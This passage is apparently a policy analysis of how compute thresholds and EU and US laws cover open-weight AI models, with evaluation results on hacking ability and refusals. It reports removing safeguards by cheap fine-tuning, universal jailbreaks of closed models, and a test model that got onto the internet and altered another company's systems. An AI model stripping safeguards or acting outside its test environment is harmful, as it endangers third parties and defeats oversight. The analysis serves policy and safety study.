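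Open-weight models can make extra computation cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A simulated hacking exercise that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Seventy attempts by a weaker model help a lot when it is easy to check which one succeeded, but much less when the model never gets past the hard step.

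Finally, a user can build software around the model, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools and divides a job into steps. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for hacking. Once someone develops a good scaffold, others can freely copy its design.

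Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on what people can do, and they want to add to rules for models, not replace them. They also note that most scaffolds add nothing important. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes an enormous amount of computation at the time of use, only people with access to large clusters will achieve it, and regulators may already be watching those clusters. So a small model with a clever scaffold probably won't overtake the best models in general, but it may match an ability that a regulator had in mind when setting the threshold a year earlier.

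Caputo partly predicted this in January 2025, when he argued that reasoning models would undermine laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. He also expected that many more companies could produce frontier models if pretraining became less important.

### How far open-weight models lag

All of these savings make it easier for open-weight developers to catch up. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a regulator's threshold covers only the leading closed-model developers, this lag roughly measures how long the rules cover every model with that ability.

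Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's. Their previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, averaged three months.

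The true gap may be larger still. Epoch's researchers note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares this Chinese open-weight model with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, but 42 percent to 78 percent on a private programming test that CAISI wrote. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

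AISI tested models specifically on hacking, which is closer to what a safety threshold is meant to catch. Its 70 short tasks ranged from some a data analyst might manage to others that demand more than ten years' experience in security, and each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. If Epoch's compute estimate is right, V4 Pro reached that level with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

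AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of nearly seven months, and V4 Pro fell short of an older, weaker Claude model. AISI therefore reports a lag of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

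The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. But AISI probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the result doesn't show whether open-weight developers will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

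CAISI found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, about four months on hacking and six overall. It had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. The lag varies with both the model and the test. By October 2026 a new version, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's own hacking index and trailed the frontier by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Nearly all these figures fall between three and eight months, but they come from different tests, so they can't show whether the lag is shrinking or growing from month to month.

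Estimates of how far open models lag behind the leading models mostly describe large models on powerful servers. In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that the comparison used hosted versions. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. People running models at home therefore wait longer for that performance than people who can rent a server, but the wait is still fairly short.

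### What compute still predicts

Training compute still matters at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effect of training compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effects of general technical progress, the developer's own methods and the peculiarities of each model. With the other factors held fixed, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

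Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while technical progress shared across the industry contributed only a factor of 7.5. Scaling alone could explain all of the improvement at the top. Technical progress and developers' own methods mattered far more for lower-scoring models, which is why reproducing an old ability came to require so much less compute.

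Developing a new AI capability usually takes an enormous training run, but a year later other companies can often reproduce it with a smaller one. A compute threshold may therefore still identify the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, even though it misses many of those who follow. That could be valuable, because a regulator who examines the first such model learns what to look for in later ones.

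This evidence has limits. OpenAI and other companies don't publish the compute for their largest models, so the researchers used outside estimates for some of them. Compute was still the main factor when they repeated the analysis without those estimates. They also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the computation those models use when answering. When they included the ten reasoning models they had found, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale. The study stops in March 2025, before most of the open-weight models discussed here existed. It also relies on a single multiple-choice test, which can't establish that compute matters equally for hacking or biology.

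The height of the threshold also matters. If the leading developers train at 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁶ will cover them but miss any follower who needs less than a tenth as much compute. With a lag of four to seven months, a regulator who learned of a dangerous ability from the first developer would have only that long to decide what to do about the rest.

### Whether large training runs stay visible

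The other condition for a working threshold is that regulators can see large training runs, which at present they mostly can. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, enough electricity for about 80,000 households. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips.

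Companies have begun to spread training across several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two forms of this in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, a single organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so the government still has one company to question. In decentralised training, many people contribute machines over the internet and no organisation is in charge.

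Both usually depend on data parallelism. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the groups periodically combine their changes. Older methods required the machines to exchange information constantly over very fast connections. With newer methods they exchange it much less often, in some cases 500 times less, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

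By July 2025, the largest models trained from scratch by decentralised training had about 10 billion parameters. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained them on machines on different continents. Even with 15 trillion tokens of data, training a model of that size would take only 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold and about one-seventieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The models also did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, although their makers were mainly trying to prove that the approach worked. Prime Intellect later used decentralised machines to train an existing model further, and the resulting reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to perform worse than the original. It isn't clear whether the decentralised method was the cause.

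Volunteers could in principle supply a lot of computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's home computers, used 280,000 graphics chips and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about four months. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting this figure directly into training compute, because training an AI model is a very different kind of work.

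They also expect large companies to stay ahead, because any method that makes scattered machines more useful will also be available to companies with big data centres, which can afford chips with much faster memory. Decentralised training may matter sooner for improving existing models, since some of that work needs less communication between machines. It also has benefits unrelated to avoiding regulators. For example, hospitals could help train a shared model without handing over patient records.

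Decentralised training could weaken rules that require the owners of large computing clusters to register them, if it became competitive. But Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised system in 2025, and the start-ups in the field were known companies that had raised about $145 million.

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have also come from companies that were easy to identify. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all announced their releases, and Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. When a compute threshold misses one of their models, it is usually because training used too few operations to reach the threshold. A regulator can identify the developer within minutes of the release but may still have no legal power over the company.

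## Whom current laws and bills cover, and whom they leave out

Whether a regulator can make Moonshot or Z.ai do anything depends on what the law says and whether anyone can enforce it. The four laws that matter most in Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four use training compute to identify the models they cover and put their main duties on the company that trained the model.

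| Law | Trigger | Who has duties | Open-weight models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ FLOP for extra duties; no revenue test | Companies that place a model on the EU market | Exempt from two basic duties, but only if the licence is free and the model carries no systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
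| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that trained such a model | No exemption | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, if the model has some connection with New York | No exemption | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only |
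| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | No exemption | Same as New York |

### The European Union

The AI Act divides general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, into two tiers. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on applying the Act normally place a model in the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This threshold is low enough that a model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good gaming computer, reaches it after about 2 trillion training tokens.

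The EU AI Act's upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which includes threats to safety or fundamental rights, as well as loss of control over the model. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

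In EU law, a model's "provider" is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it there in the course of business, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that a free release can count. So a Chinese company can become a provider in the EU by posting weights for anyone to download, even if it sells nothing to Europeans. A hosting company that later runs the same weights normally has no provider duties for the model, because it wasn't the first to supply them.

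Providers in both tiers have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from the first two duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption makes some sense because outsiders can examine a published model for themselves. Keeping the other two duties also makes sense, because outsiders can't tell from the weights what data went into training.

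Many models that people call open don't qualify for the exemption. A model loses it if the licence makes commercial users pay, because the Commission treats that as making money from the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Collecting users' personal data in return for access usually ends the exemption too. Posting a model on an open repository doesn't in itself count as making money from it, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence requires larger companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model.

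K3's licence may not matter, because no open-weight model with systemic risk gets the exemption. The provider of such a model has all four basic duties and several more. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the additional duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also monitor and report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights just as well as OpenAI can test a hosted model, but monitoring incidents is much harder once other people are running the model.

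A modifier can also become a provider, but only if it changes the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A modifier that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

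Hardly anyone who modifies a model will cross the threshold of a third of its original training compute. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion weights for each token. A third of that compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modifier would have to train the model on another 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission also expects few current modifications to qualify, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

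Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest. Researchers removed the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to undo safeguards against harmful behaviour. A rule based on compute is a reasonable way to identify those who have added a lot of new ability to a model, but it will never identify someone who has only removed a model's refusals.

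The Commission has some room to deal with this. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves provider status for exceptional cases and ties those cases to the one-third figure, so a modifier would have a strong counterargument. A high threshold also makes sense because most of the many modified models people publish are harmless.

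### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its duties begin in stages in 2027 and 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are so alike and developers of frontier models will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country.

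*California SB 53* (2025), a statute reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a short report when releasing it, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employee whistleblowers.

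A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

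The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any sensitive parts removed. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own safety plan, so an auditor could approve a developer that followed a weak plan.

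All three laws cover the release of open weights. A developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and publishing the weights clearly does this. An open-weight developer can disregard the risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

In other places the drafting suits hosted models better. A large developer's plan must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but this requirement no longer applies once the developer publishes them. The developer must also report a death caused by the theft of a closed frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. It probably doesn't have to file a report if someone legally downloads an open-weight frontier model, strips out its refusals and uses it to kill ten people. The licence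 allowed the modification, so it doesn't count as unauthorised tampering, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe.

The laws also don't count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds research to these purposes. A developer could publish weights under a research-only licence and argue that it had not deployed the model. A court might reject that argument if anyone could download the files, but the wording leaves room for it.

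The compute threshold excludes far more models than any of these details do. Kimi K3 almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so it is probably outside all three laws. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts even GPT-5 slightly below the threshold, although OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above it.

California's legislators acknowledged gaps in SB 53, writing into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consult the open-source community and consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. It can only recommend changes, so lowering the threshold would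 take another vote by the legislature.

The revenue test creates a smaller gap. A start-up could raise a billion dollars, train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and publish the weights while earning very little. It would have the basic duties of a frontier developer, but the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a threshold based on research spending, which would cover such a company in full.

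### Voluntary testing by the federal government

Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal government relies on the voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026. On 4 August, White House officials told leading American AI companies that these reviews would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The government had not published the framework for the reviews. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, interprets the exclusion as also covering American open-weight models, including those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.

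MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models, and the campaigners argued that such models help smaller businesses compete. MacCarthy also opposes bans, but he thinks the exclusion goes too far because a developer that decides to publish its weights still has the same responsibility to find out whether the model is dangerous.

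MacCarthy gives an example from Meta. An outside testing company misconfigured a security test of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing the new model from a review that the old one would have faced just because its weights will be public. If anything, the planned release makes a review more urgent, since Meta can't take the weights back once they are published.

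Opponents of testing open-weight models argue that it would be pointless, because reviewers would approve a model with its safeguards in place and criminals would use one without them. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, although the operator can respond if it notices. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards before testing to find out what a criminal would get. They would also have to check whether the model's answers would work. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and received a reply, but doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked.

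The exclusion matters less for Chinese models than for American ones. Chinese developers may never have volunteered for an American review, and the government can test their models once the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, although by then the result can't change what the developer publishes. Meta, an American company that has signed the White House accord, could have given the government a model weeks before release, when there was still time to fix a problem or keep the weights private.

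### Bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would replace voluntary review with binding duties. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending its development, release or internal use.

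*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these changes is specific to open weights, and Crowell & Moring's account of the original bill mentions no separate rule for them.

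An emergency order would work well against an American developer that had announced a release but not yet published the weights. After publication, it wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the order applies to the developer's actions, so it isn't clear that the Secretary could use it to make a hosting company stop running the model.

The other proposal, from Senate negotiators, would create a duty of care requiring AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, wrote in mid-September that nobody had published a text, so there was no wording on open weights to examine. The power to block a release would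 suit open-weight models, since it would apply while the developer still controlled them.

The scope of the Senate draft is a bigger worry. It would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text defined these models relative to the frontier, an open-weight model that trailed by six months might never be covered, even if it had all the capabilities that had worried the senators six months earlier. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, it could remove the state duties that already apply to open-weight frontier models without replacing them.

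The midterm elections have made both proposals less certain. Democrats won majorities in both houses and take control in January 2027. John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators leading the negotiations, will then lose their positions as majority leader and chair of the Commerce Committee. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of a Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to introduce it again. They would also need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

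Two other proposals would affect open weights more directly. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. If it covered developers of open-weight models, they could comply only by not publishing the weights. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on how he drafts it, the act might cover people who publish tools for removing a model's refusals, or even people who publish the modified models, regardless of how much compute they used.

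### One model and four parties

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face. A large American cloud company hosts the model for customers in the United States and Europe. A security start-up in San Francisco fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing questions about hacking, because its customers want to test their own networks. The start-up publishes its version, and a man in Chicago downloads and runs it on his own server.

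| Party | EU AI Act | The three state laws | Federal voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | All basic and systemic-risk duties | None | Reportedly excluded |
| American cloud company | Normally none for the model itself | None | None |
| Start-up | None | None | None |
| Private user | None | None | None |

Because the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model, EU law requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. This applies even if the model's licence is completely free, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk. These duties don't extend to the other three. The cloud company didn't develop the model and wasn't the first to supply it to Europeans, the start-up's fine-tuning took only three millionths of the original compute, and the man in Chicago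 isn't placing anything on the European market.

In California, New York and Illinois, nobody in the chain has any duty under the frontier laws, because the model was trained with only a fifth of the compute that would make it a frontier model. This would be true even if the developer earned a billion dollars a year. Other laws still apply. If the user breaks into a company's network, he commits a crime whatever software he used, and his victims might sue him or the start-up, though civil liability raises separate questions.

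Suppose the developer had used ten times as much compute, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, it would have to publish a report when it released the weights and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It might never discover one, because it can't see what the man in Chicago is doing. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the start-up or a victim could alert the state instead.

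The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would presumably cover the model if a cloud company served it from a data centre there. If the Chinese developer had more than $500 million in revenue, it would also have to file a statement with the state naming its major owners and a contact person. Illinois has a similar requirement.

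Both states can charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current statement. On a literal reading, the cloud company might have to pay because the Chinese developer hadn't filed. But neither law defines "large frontier model", and only large developers have a duty to file, so the cloud company would have a good defence.

Even with the larger model, the start-up would probably have no duties under the California and New York laws, because they define a frontier developer by the compute it has used for training, and the start-up used almost none. The Illinois definition is looser, and a prosecutor could try to count the original training run towards the start-up's total. That would make anyone who lightly fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer, which the legislators probably did not intend.

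### Gaps in wording and gaps in enforcement

For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of the empty cells in the table result from how the laws are worded. These laws give the cloud company and the start-up no duties, but both are American businesses with addresses and bank accounts, and a court could easily make them comply. Legislators could add duties for them, and existing means of enforcement would be enough, although legislators would have to decide which duties were worth imposing.

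The AI Act, by contrast, clearly covers the Chinese developer, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But it would struggle to collect the fine if the company has no money or staff in the EU and Chinese courts won't help. Regulators could contact the developer through a representative in the EU, but only if the developer appoints one. The Commission might also ask Hugging Face to remove the model, though existing copies would remain.

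A foreign regulator's influence over a developer depends largely on how much business the developer does abroad. Alibaba sells cloud services in many countries and has a lot to lose from a dispute with a European or American regulator. Moonshot sells access to K3 through its own API, so it has some foreign income at risk. A laboratory that only gives away weights has little foreign income to lose. MacCarthy wants the United States to make compliance with safety rules a condition of access to its market for every model, open or closed. This would give a company like Alibaba a reason to cooperate. It would have less effect on a laboratory that sells nothing in America, unless the government also stopped American companies from hosting the laboratory's models.

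Fines matter less in the American state laws, even against companies the states can easily penalize. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to produce. A Chinese developer that ignored New York's filing requirement for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. American developers probably comply more to protect their reputations and their relations with government than to avoid these fines, and a foreign developer may care about neither.

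Regulators also have to know whether a model is above the threshold. Developers know their own training compute, but many don't publish it, and outside estimates are too rough to settle a close case such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek said the model was below the European line, the Commission would have trouble proving otherwise without records held in China. The start-up in San Francisco may also have to work out whether it has used a third of the original model's training compute without knowing that figure.

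Neither kind of gap is easy to close for private users. Legislators didn't write these laws to cover them, and even if they had, regulators would have no practical way of knowing that someone was running the model until that person did something that attracted attention.

American legislators could close the most obvious gap in the state laws' wording by lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese developer would then have duties in California, New York and Illinois as well as Europe, but the states would have the same difficulty enforcing them as the Commission. The cloud company and the start-up would still have no duties, although they are the two businesses in the chain that American courts can most easily reach.

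## How much risk open release adds, and whether restricting it helps

A legislature could close some of these gaps by giving duties to more of the businesses in the chain. It could also try to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous weights in the first place. The argument for restricting open release rests on three premises:

1. Publishing weights gives people who want to do harm something they couldn't already get from existing models and tools.
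2. A restriction would keep that ability away from them.
3. The harm it prevented would outweigh what everyone else lost.

How well each premise holds depends on the harm. It also depends on the restriction, because a rule covering every open-weight model would have far greater downsides than one covering only models with proven dangerous abilities.

### Measuring the added risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They were responding to studies that skipped this comparison. One study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release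 Risk Management* (2026) still treats marginal risk as central to analysing open-weight releases.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis of the risk added by open models into six steps. In the case of scam emails tailored to their recipients, an analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then asks how common such scams would be without open models. Third, the analyst examines existing defences, such as spam filters, which can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

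Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the team took its method from ordinary computer security.

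How much risk an open release appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts at some harmful task succeed with web search alone, and that six open models released one after another each raise the figure by two points. Each increase may seem too small to justify a restriction, but together they bring the success rate to 22 percent, more than double the rate with web search alone. A regulator who compares each new model only with the latest open one could therefore approve all six.

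Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Open models have made it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. People were already doing this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models add considerable risk. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, which lets people with no technical skill make as many pictures as they like. The operator of a hosted image model can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents that harmed people and warn that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate them.

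But restricting new releases would do little about this. Many of the image models people use for this purpose can run on a phone or laptop, and the copies already in circulation will keep working. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think stopping these models from spreading is generally not feasible. They prefer action against the people who distribute versions tailored for abuse, and against the images themselves.

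### Cyber attack

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for decades and defenders could run the same tools first. In early 2024 they knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that the operators of hosted models would reliably spot misuse, because a criminal looking for a flaw sends much the same request as a security engineer. Their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly favour attackers.

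The open-weight models of 2026 make those assumptions less reliable. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

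CAISI had more mixed results with the same model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The model seems to refuse based more on stated bad intentions than on the danger of the work. That probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks did not include a stated criminal purpose.

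Neither result shows much about determined attackers, who can remove the refusals after downloading the weights. Refusals mainly affect people who are unable or unwilling to remove them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2's capabilities without safeguards matter more. CAISI tested them with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strongest on short, well-defined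 technical tasks, including some that required it to change its approach after a failed first attempt.

These scores can understate how much risk an open model adds. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer filters off, but the public uses those models with the filters on. A criminal could use all of GLM-5.2's abilities but only whatever they could get past Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.8. If those safeguards work well, GLM-5.2 may be more useful to the criminal even though it is the weaker model.

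Some closed models have weaker safeguards, though. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As long as criminals can get harmful help from those models, GLM-5.2 adds less risk. xAI and Google can fix the jailbreaks they know about, and if they do, GLM-5.2 will add more.

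In July 2026, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. So despite its size, K3 seemed to add little help for someone attempting the hardest kind of exploit.

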